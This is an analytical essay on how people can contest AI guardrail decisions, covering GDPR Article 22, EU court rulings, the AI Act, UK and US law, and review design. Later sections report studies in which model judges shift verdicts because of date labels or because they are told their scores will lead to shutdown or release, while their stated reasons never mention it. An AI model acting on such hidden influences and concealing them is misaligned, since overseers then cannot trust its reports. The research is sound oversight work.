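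Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but a block is a decision in the ordinary sense. The guardrail assesses an action rather than a person, so a company could argue that it made no decision about anyone. That argument is weak if the block plainly disadvantages someone, because Article 22 is concerned with effects.

The right applies only if software made the decision alone. A guardrail that blocks an action without human review meets this condition. One that refers the action to a person may not meet it, if that person really makes the decision.

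The effect must be serious, either legal or similarly significant. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract. A recital in the GDPR gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, it also matters how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes or discriminates against someone.

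The payroll block was an automated decision, but it caused the employee only a delay and an awkward call from the accountant. That is very unlikely to be serious enough to trigger the GDPR's rights on automated decisions. A penalty for the late tax filing would be more serious, but it would fall on the company, and the GDPR gives rights only to human beings.

A company can break Article 22 even if nobody objects, although the article is worded as a right. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the article as a prohibition in principle, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. A company therefore needs a legal ground before it lets software make a serious decision about someone.

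### The exceptions and their safeguards

The three grounds are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises it, and that the person has given explicit consent. Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions for decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

Under Article 22(3), a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives a short summary for the public.

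The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For a guardrail on an office agent, that is normally the employer. The guardrail's provider is usually a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. A person who wants to contest a verdict would therefore approach the employer, even if the provider holds the score.

The safeguards apply only to automated decisions that the GDPR permits. If a company has no legal ground for a serious automated decision, offering a review afterwards doesn't make the decision lawful. The person affected can complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage.

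### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused one person a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it worked, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

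In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The ruling concerns credit, but its broad reading of "decision" should also apply to guardrails that refer doubtful actions to staff. If a guardrail refers 400 actions in a month and staff follow its recommendation in 396, someone seriously affected by one of those actions could argue that the guardrail made the decision. Testing that argument requires a log that contains the recommendation, the reviewer's answer and enough other cases to show how often the two differ.

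The ruling could also let people bring a claim against a guardrail's provider. A provider that only runs the check for an employer remains a processor. But if a provider combined flags from many customers into its own risk score for each user and sold that score, it would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision covered by Article 22. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

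The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If the payroll block were serious enough for Article 22 to apply, the company would have to give the employee more than two logits and the equation that turns them into 0.62. It could say, for example, "If the accountant's address had been on the contact list, the score would have been 0.21 and the email would have gone out." To support that claim, the company would have to rerun the March version of the guardrail with the address on the list, and if the verdicts vary, run both inputs many times.

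The words "actually applied" also make it risky to copy the guardrail's recorded reason into a reply. For 27 of CASCADE's blocks, the reply would have described a procedure that the guardrail never applied. The record of which stage set the verdict is better evidence of what it applied.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company can't decide for itself whether to withhold information on this ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. The Court also ruled that national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. An employer can't hand over a score that only the provider holds, so the contract for a hosted guardrail should let the employer obtain the score for an authority or a court.

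### Access to the log itself

*Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, dealt directly with logs. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had looked at the employee's customer data in late 2013. The employee asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said the colleagues were checking for a possible conflict of interest but refused to name them.

The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to the dates and purposes of such lookups, but not normally to the names of staff who acted on the employer's instructions. A person can get those names only if they are essential for exercising that person's rights, and the employees' rights must also be considered.

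Article 15 covers all uses of personal data, so this ruling applies much more widely than Article 22. In the payroll case, the log shows that the office agent opened the payroll file shortly before the guardrail blocked the email. Everyone on the payroll sheet could ask when the company's systems had read their data and for what purpose. To answer, the company would need a log that links the file to those people, because an entry naming only `march_payroll.xlsx` doesn't identify anyone.

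The Court protected the staff's names for the sake of their privacy, and an agent has no privacy. The company would therefore find it hard to justify refusing to say that an agent had read the file, although no ruling yet covers this. But the name of the employee who instructed the agent has the same protection as the names of the bank's staff.

### A person who only confirms

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each automated decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

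Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had made the decisions by automated means, and described the human involvement as not much more than a symbolic act. Its reasons were that Uber had not shown what qualifications the team had or how it had reached its conclusions, and that the drivers had had no chance to speak to the people who made the decision.

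A lower court had believed Uber, but the company later lost, largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. A log entry that reads "human approved" would not show this either. A company that wants to prove real human involvement should record who reviewed the case, what they could see, how long they took, whether they heard from the person affected and whether they had the power to reach a different result. Recording how often reviewers reached a different result also helps. According to Anthropic's engineering account, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A company whose reviewers approved decisions at a similar rate would need other evidence that they had considered each case.

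In related rulings on the same day, the court applied Article 22 to automated processes that outsiders would rarely recognize as decisions. It required Ola to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and it gave little weight to the companies' claims of trade secrecy. These national rulings don't bind courts in other countries, but they are consistent with what the Court of Justice later decided.

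### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

As of early December 2026, the EU has adopted its amendments to the AI Act but not the proposed changes to the GDPR. Those changes are in a separate proposal, usually called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission published in November 2025. Member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, final talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February.

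The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22(1) with a statement that a company may make serious automated decisions if one of the three exceptions applies. The exceptions would stay the same, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), member states' first compromise appeared to drop the change.

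The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, restores the wording about a right and keeps human intervention and the chance to state one's view and contest the decision. It would still make the contract exception easier to use. According to one recital, a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online service could then use the exception to defend automatic suspensions even if it has staff who could review them, but it would still have to let users contest the result. Member states negotiated for five more months after this draft, so the final wording may differ.

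The proposed limits on access requests could matter more to people who dispute a block. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That might well include a request from an employee who wants the payroll record to win an argument with a manager. The May draft instead requires the company to show that the person intended abuse, such as asking for data only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. It also mentions requests intended to harm a court case, and companies could try to stretch that to cover ordinary preparation for a lawsuit.

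A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Turki also notes that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work.

The Commission also proposed that data should not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the people the data describes. A guardrail provider whose logs contained only user codes might then have been free to ignore access requests. According to White, member states rejected this and want to keep the existing definition.

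### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the amended AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, gives an explanation to people whom a decision affects if it meets these conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the AI system's output.
- The system is high-risk because it is in one of the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment. Critical infrastructure is the one listed area that Article 86 leaves out.
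- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. If a recruiter reads an agent's ranking carefully before choosing, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the employer must still explain to an unsuccessful applicant what the agent contributed. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR normally takes precedence for fully automated decisions.

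The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027. An employer who received a request today could reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. It is safest to assume that the right will have no practical effect until then. Even after that date, the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

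Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to an explanation or a new decision.

| Right | Must the decision be fully automated? | Must the effect be serious? | What the person gets |
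|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, access | No | No | Their personal data, and the purposes of its use |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), logic | Yes | Yes | An intelligible account of the procedure |
| GDPR Article 22(3), safeguards | Yes | Yes | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a chance to contest |
| AI Act Article 86, explanation | No | Yes | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

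### The UK and two US states

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in early 2026. A company no longer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions to make a serious automated decision, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health records. But it must give the person information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can define meaningful involvement in more detail by regulation.

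Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, lets consumers question the result of profiling when a company uses it to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or housing. The consumer can learn the reason and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different result. They can also review the data the company used and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision made again. This is closer to a real right to challenge a decision than most US laws offer. But the Act doesn't protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, so neither the finance employee nor a job applicant could normally use it.

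California's privacy law covers employees and job applicants. Regulations that the state adopted in 2025 require companies that use automated technology to replace human judgment in decisions on matters such as lending, housing, healthcare and employment to explain how it reached a decision if the person affected asks. Companies must also let people opt out unless an exception applies. One exception is for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations define human involvement more precisely than EU law does. The human involved must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

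### Three cases

EU law gives quite different answers in these three cases:

| Case | Likely rights | Against whom | Records that would prove the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail blocks a coding agent's upload | Access to the user's own data | The employer, or the service provider if the user has a personal account | The user's messages, the proposed upload and the verdict |
| A guardrail blocks a job offer and the applicant loses the post | Explanation, human intervention and perhaps compensation | The employer | The blocked offer, the verdict and what the agent did next |
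| A provider suspends an account after repeated flags | Explanation and human intervention, if the user depends on the account | The service provider | Every flag with its input, the number of unflagged actions, the suspension rule and any human review |

#### The blocked upload

A developer asks a coding agent to upload a test file to a partner's server, but the guardrail blocks the upload and the developer loses an hour. This isn't serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, and an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so neither law gives the developer a right to contest the block. The developer can contest it only through the employer's own procedures or the contract with the provider, if either allows it.

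The developer can still ask for their personal data under Article 15. Their messages clearly count, and the verdict may too. The Court of Justice decided in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a guardrail's verdict on a named user's instruction is arguably similar. But a company normally has a month to answer such a request, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the developer should ask the employer to preserve the transcript at the same time.

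The developer's legal position would change if the employer used the blocks to judge staff, for example by ranking developers by how often the guardrail stops their agents and dismissing those with the most blocks. The ranking is profiling, and Annex III includes systems intended for evaluating workers' performance. The employer would then be basing a serious decision about developers on a log they previously had no right to contest.

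#### The blocked job offer

A recruitment agent ranks the applicants, chooses one and writes an email offering the job. The guardrail blocks the email because it contains salary details and the address is unfamiliar. The agent gets no reply, treats this as a refusal and offers the job to the next person on the list, who accepts.

The first applicant has a good argument under Article 22, because no person was involved and losing a job is serious. The employer might reply that the guardrail judged only an email, and that losing the email was a technical fault, as if a spam filter had caught it. But the agent then passed over the applicant because of that fault, so the two steps together decided who got the job. No ruling settles whether a court should look at the block alone or at the whole sequence. *SCHUFA* supports looking at the whole sequence, because the Court did not allow SCHUFA and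 the lender to avoid Article 22 by dividing the decision between them.

If a recruiter had approved the second offer, the employer would argue that a person had decided. The Uber ruling suggests that it matters what information the recruiter had. A recruiter who saw only "first choice did not respond" could not have corrected the mistake.

The most valuable record is the blocked offer. The applicant can use it to show that they lost the post because of the block, which they must do to claim compensation, since a breach of the GDPR without any damage isn't enough. Without this record, the employer could plausibly maintain that it had never chosen this applicant. The record also has to link the block to the second offer. If it stores only the final email, the second applicant will appear to have been the agent's first choice.

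From December 2027, Article 86 may help even if a recruiter made the final decision. The employer would have to explain the agent's role, and an explanation that left out the guardrail would be misleading. The main difficulty is that the applicant doesn't know any of this happened. The GDPR requires employers to tell applicants in advance that they make automated decisions covered by Article 22, but a general notice on a careers page wouldn't reveal that an offer existed.

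#### The suspended account

A freelance translator uses an AI service for all their work. A classifier flags some of their requests, and the service automatically suspends an account after five flags in a month. The translator can't finish an assignment and loses the client.

The result depends heavily on what the account was for. Someone who used it to plan holidays has probably suffered only an inconvenience. The translator has lost income, as the Uber drivers did, and has a much better claim that the effect was serious. The claim is against the provider, which runs the service and sets the rule. The provider would probably rely on the contract exception, and would then have to offer human intervention and let the translator contest the suspension. The AI Act is less likely to help, because suspending a customer isn't normally in a listed area. It might help workers suspended by their own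 platform, since Annex III covers systems for ending work relationships. Some users can also appeal under the Digital Services Act.

Five flags may sound like strong evidence, but that depends on how much the translator used the service. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, and the translator makes 2,000 of them in a month. The expected number of wrong flags is 8. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching five is

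$$1 - e^{-8}\left(1 + 8 + \frac{8^2}{2!} + \frac{8^3}{3!} + \frac{8^4}{4!}\right) \approx 0.90$$

An innocent translator therefore has a 90% chance of losing the account. Someone who makes 100 harmless requests a month can expect 0.4 wrong flags and has almost no chance of reaching five. The record should therefore include the number of unflagged requests as well as the flags. The errors may not be independent, because a translator who works on crime novels could trigger the same mistake every day. A reviewer would need the text of each flagged request to check for this.

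### When the harm comes from an allow

Articles 15, 22 and 86 mainly help someone who knows that a decision went against them. If the guardrail had allowed the payroll email and the address had belonged to a fraudster, the people on the payroll sheet would have little reason to contest the verdict, because reversing it would not recover the file. They would want compensation, which they would have to seek under other law.

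Their best claim is under the GDPR's security rules, which require the company to protect personal data with appropriate measures and to pay for damage caused by failing to do so. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a leak alone doesn't show that the measures were inadequate, but that the company has to prove they were appropriate. The Court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The company therefore has the greatest need for a good record of the guardrail's decision to allow the action, to show that it had a sensible policy and threshold and that the guardrail was working.

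The staff must first find out about the leak. The GDPR requires a company to tell them if the leak is likely to put them at high risk, as a stolen payroll file probably would. The company must also notify the data protection authority of these leaks and most lower-risk ones, normally within 72 hours. The Council's May draft would limit this second duty to high-risk leaks, so authorities would hear about fewer wrong allows. Companies would still have to document the other leaks.

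The lender that issued a loan in a stolen name has no claim under these rules, because none of the leaked data was about the lender. It would have to rely on contract or national negligence law, and in many countries it is difficult to win a claim against a stranger for purely financial loss.

A new EU directive on product liability may help when a guardrail allows an agent to destroy something. It covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. If a guardrail allowed an agent to erase a family's photographs, the family could claim for the lost data by showing that the software was defective and that the defect caused the loss. They would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. The directive doesn't cover data that people use for work, so it would not help a company whose agent deleted a customer database.

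Once the family has presented a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include the guardrail's log. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider rebuts this. A provider that kept no record of the guardrail's decision to allow the action has none to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes the claim excessively hard to prove and the family shows that a defect is likely.

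## How should a disputed block be reviewed?

The finance employee probably has no legal right to a review of the payroll block, but the company has good reasons to offer one. A mistaken block will soon affect colleagues too, and if the block was correct, the employee needs to understand why before trying to send the file some other way.

### What a challenge needs besides an explanation

An explanation is of little use to the employee unless someone will consider their objection. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which people learn of the decision and that they can contest it, receive an explanation, and can then start a review. Before this, the organisation has to decide which decisions people can contest, who may contest them, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. In the payroll case, the company would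 have to decide whether the accountant or the staff whose data is in the file could also object.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting a decision is more than getting a person to intervene or objecting to the outcome in general. On this view, "The accountant changed firms in February, and here is the message about it" is a challenge because the reviewer has to answer that specific point, while "Please unblock my email" is barely one.

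Kaminski and Urban sort systems for contesting decisions along two axes, from rules to standards and from procedure to substance. A rule fixes the details in advance, such as how long people have to complain, while a standard gives them a right to contest and leaves the details to whoever runs the process. A purely procedural system guarantees the employee a hearing, while a substantive one also sets out grounds for winning, such as a rule that finance staff may send payroll files to the company's current accountant. For a guardrail, I think fixed deadlines and written grounds are better than a general promise of review, because the payroll tax filing is due the next day and a vague right could easily take a week to exercise.

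Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, wants people to be able to contest a system at every stage of its life. The finance department could then have objected to the contact-list rule before the guardrail applied it. Almada also warns that people may lack the information they need to use their right to human intervention, and that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. Alfrink and colleagues similarly look for ways to contest a system from the first business plan to monitoring after release. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports that their features include human review on request and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. Such tools could help the staff on the payroll sheet, who will never hear about this email.

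These writers disagree about where to put the effort. Kaminski and Urban defend an individual right, as well as regulation of whole systems. Almada and Alfrink's group put more weight on design. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the features of systems and too little on organisations, including whether staff feel able to criticise or reject a system. An appeal button on the payroll guardrail, for example, won't help much if employees think using it marks them as careless with data.

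A common objection to individual appeals is that they burden the people least able to use them. A confident manager will probably appeal, but a temporary worker may not know how. In the survey by Myers West, some of the 245 users who chose not to appeal said they didn't know how. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* proposes that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, rather than the person contesting it having to prove it wrong. If an employee wins an appeal, the company can also reduce the burden on others by searching its records for emails that the guardrail blocked for the same reason and contacting their senders.

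### Three questions about the blocked email

Suppose policy 9, in force on 30 March, let finance staff send payroll files to the company's accountants, but only at addresses on the contact list. The reviewer should first check whether the record is accurate, then whether policy 9 supported the block, and finally whether policy 9 was justified.

To check the record, the reviewer compares its tool call with the agent's transcript and checks the stored file against its hash. The reviewer also confirms that the score of 0.62 is above the threshold of 0.50, that the model stage set the verdict, and that the address was missing from the contact list that day. All of this holds for the payroll email. If the guardrail had received a mistyped address or an old copy of the list, the reviewer would have to correct that before going further, because debating the policy is pointless if the facts are wrong.

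Policy 9 also supported the block. It required the recipient to be the company's accountant and the address to be on the list. The recipient was the accountant, but the address wasn't listed. A reviewer should consider whether the policy supported the block separately from what information the guardrail had. If policy 9 had allowed payroll files to go to the accountant at any genuine address, the block would have been wrong under the policy, even though the guardrail couldn't have verified that the new address was genuine.

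It is harder to say whether policy 9 was justified. The contact-list rule protects against a fraudster who poses as the accountant, but it also blocks legitimate email whenever a contact changes email address and nobody updates the list. It would be reasonable for the company to keep the rule and add a fast way to verify a new address. Policy 11 drops the rule for finance staff instead, so it would also let the email through if the address belonged to a fraudster.

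The reviewer who applies a policy usually shouldn't be the person who decides whether the policy is good. Most cases won't need both people. In Weng and colleagues' main collection of agent records, human labels under the strict and lenient standards differed for only about 10% of records. A guardrail's disputed blocks will include a larger share of borderline cases, but many objections should still be about the facts or what the policy says.

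Rerunning the model doesn't answer any of the three questions. If 13 of 20 reruns end in a block, the company can truthfully say that the model would usually block such an email. But that doesn't show whether the record of 30 March is accurate or whether the policy is worth having. Nor does it show that the model read the policy correctly, because a model can misread a policy in the same way every time. Asking a different model doesn't help much either. When Weng and colleagues gave the same cases to different judges, pairs of judges agreed on between 63% and 88% of them, so the result would depend partly on which second model the company chose.

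### What the review can change

The remedy depends on which answer was unfavourable to the company:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The record is wrong | Add a correction, keep the original entry and decide again on the right facts |
| The policy did not support the block | Release the email and look for other blocks with the same cause |
| The policy supported the block, but new evidence removes the danger | Release this email and update the contact list |
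| The policy was not justified | Change the rule, then reconsider earlier blocks under it |
| The block was right and still is | Uphold it, with reasons that answer the employee's points |

If the accountant confirms the new address by phone, the payroll email belongs in the third row, because the block was not a mistake but the employee still gets the email released. If the system offered only "upheld" and "overturned", the reviewer would have to either record the block as a mistake or refuse the employee's request.

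Releasing the email doesn't undo harm that has already happened, so compensation is a separate matter. The company bears any tax penalty. But if the delay had cost the accountant a fee, or the company had disciplined the employee for missing the deadline, the company should put that right too. Fast review is the cheapest remedy, because a reviewer who answers within two hours on 30 March can prevent most of these losses.

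### Is the rationale good evidence?

A reviewer can check whether the payroll email's recipient was unknown, as the rationale stated, but the guardrail may have blocked the email for a different reason. Researchers test for this by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the model's stated reasons mention the change.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They labelled one text as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025, and then swapped the labels. The texts stayed the same and the temperature was zero. These are the results for 100 pairs of creative writing:

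| Judge | Change in how often it chose the first text, after the swap | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

Claude 3 Haiku is the clearest case, because the date label had a huge effect on its choices and it never gave the date as a reason. The figures at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence, because the last column covers all of a judge's reasons, including those for choices the label didn't affect. If the label affected only a few of Gemini's choices, even perfectly honest reasons would rarely mention it. Mentioning the date also didn't stop it from influencing verdicts. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned it in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but swapping the labels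 still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, studied verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe", which are closer to a guardrail's work. They gave three judges the same 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the others added a sentence about what the judge's scores would lead to, such as retraining the evaluated model, shutting it down permanently or releasing it to millions of users. The effect was largest in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses "unsafe" under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of this judge's written reasoning texts for words about these consequences and found none.

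The effect on verdicts is less certain than the abstract suggests. A fall of 9.8 points is about 15 responses out of 150, and this judge sampled its answers at temperature 0.6, so some would have changed on an identical rerun. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency, but that count includes comparisons with no change. The absence of any mention is harder to dismiss, although a keyword search can miss an unusual paraphrase.

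The results of this kind of research depend heavily on how researchers check whether a model has acknowledged an influence. Earlier work reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in its prompt 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three ways of detecting such acknowledgements, including a simple text search and a separate language-model judge. Young concludes that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that one number can capture. The general finding that stated reasons often leave out real influences is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. Marioriyad's and Gupta's groups also tested older models that rate text, so the size of the problem in current guardrails is unknown.

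A reviewer can still use the rationale in two ways. The first is to check whether the address was on the contact list, which can be settled whatever caused the verdict. The second is to rerun the March guardrail with the address added to the list. If the score drops well below 0.50, the missing address probably caused the block. If the score hardly moves, something else did, and the reviewer can try changing the file name or the wording of the covering note. But a reviewer should never conclude that a factor had no influence just because the rationale doesn't mention it.

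Companies can also change how the guardrail produces its reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had model judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program, with correct labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge attached. They measured changes in the verdict, and also how far the explanation shifted towards the label when the verdict stayed the same. This shift was substantial, so a model can give different reasons for the same verdict. Their remedy makes the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The software then locks the notes, and the judge scores the summaries from them alone. This made judges markedly less sensitive to labels.

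A guardrail could do the same with the payroll email by first noting that the address is missing from the contact list and that the file contains staff data, and then giving a score. The notes could still be wrong or incomplete, but a reviewer could check each one against the input, and the guardrail couldn't change them afterward to fit the score.

### How well do people review?

Human review is only a safeguard if the human notices mistakes. Anthropic reports a 2026 study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the same commands past auto mode's classifier. Anthropic's figures imply these results:

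| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89.0%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total to only 89.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

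The study has several limits. Anthropic paid for it, hired the testers through a research vendor, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. Someone who refused every request would have scored 100%, so the study doesn't show whether people or the classifier wrongly block more requests, which is what matters to the finance employee.

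Above all, approving a request in passing is very different from reviewing a dispute. The testers saw a stream of mostly harmless requests in the middle of other work. An appeals reviewer gets one case, knows that somebody disagrees with the verdict, and has time to investigate. Anthropic's usage data suggests that the setting matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though part of this gap may be because a plan contains more to disagree with. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence against relying on constant permission requests but weak evidence about appeals.

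An appeals reviewer may also defer to the guardrail and leave wrong blocks in place, just as the testers let dangerous commands through by going along with the agent. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on how readily people accept automated recommendations without much scrutiny. Buçinca's group also found that designs which make people think for themselves can reduce this. For the payroll email, a simple design would show the reviewer the request, the contact list and the policy, and ask for a provisional answer before revealing the guardrail's score and rationale.

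In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests judging a person's involvement by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. By these tests, the reviewer in the payroll case needs the power to release the email, enough knowledge of payroll to recognise a normal request, and enough time to phone the accountant. A record of the call is evidence of diligence. Independence rules out the person who wrote policy 9, and probably the employee's manager, who wants the tax filing to go out on time.

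A company can't assume that its reviewers meet these tests. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that human oversight may fail to protect people, or even make things worse for them, unless someone keeps checking how well it works. The company could occasionally add old cases to the review queue, including some blocks known to be correct and some known to be wrong. The results would show whether a reviewer is upholding every block in deference to the guardrail or releasing every one in deference to the person who complained.

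### A design that lets reviewers challenge single arguments

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* describes how to build this kind of review into software. Its agents label data from heating and cooling equipment, and when a label is in doubt, they submit separate arguments for and against each candidate label. Each argument is listed with its source and a base score between 0 and 1. A reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the software recalculates the scores after each change. It then selects the label with the highest total. No decision takes effect until the review ends.

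In one example, the agents must decide what a temperature sensor called AHU-1-DISCH-T measures. One agent sees only the name and argues for discharge air, while another has read the manual and argues for mixed air. The two answers have almost equal scores, at 0.045 and 0.044. When the reviewer rejects an argument that relies only on the abbreviation, the score for mixed air rises to 0.821. The reviewer then adds an argument that cites the manual, which raises the score to 1.758. Anyone can later repeat this calculation from the stored arguments without running a language model.

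The strength $s$ of an argument $x$ depends on its base score $\tau$ and on the arguments that support or attack it:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\Big(\tau(x) + 0.3\sum_{\text{supporters}} s - 0.3\sum_{\text{attackers}} s\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The software repeats this ten times, by which point the values have settled. A candidate's score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it.

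Suppose the company used this method on the payroll block. The guardrail lists two arguments for blocking: the address is missing from the contact list (base score 0.80), and the file contains staff data (base score 0.70). The reviewer phones the accountant, then adds an argument against blocking, to which the software assigns its standard base score of 0.85.

| Stage of the review | Score for blocking |
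|---|---|
| The guardrail's two arguments | 1.45 |
| The reviewer adds the phone call | 0.76 |
| The reviewer also rejects the argument about the contact list | −0.04 |

"Release" would have its own score, and the higher of the two would win. The phone call should settle the matter, because it removes the reason for worrying about the list. But the formula treats the call as one argument among three, so the score for blocking stays well above zero until the reviewer also rejects the argument about the list. The paper acknowledges a related problem, that two arguments from the same source can raise a score without adding independent evidence. I would therefore keep the set of arguments and the right to challenge each one, but let the reviewer make the final decision instead of the formula.

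The design also assigns a named owner to the threshold that determines which cases get a full review. The paper proposes that a reviewed decision could serve as a precedent for later cases, but only after a separate check. Withdrawing a precedent would flag every decision that relied on it. If the accountant's new address later proved to be fraudulent, the company could use those flags to find the other emails it had released based on the first review.

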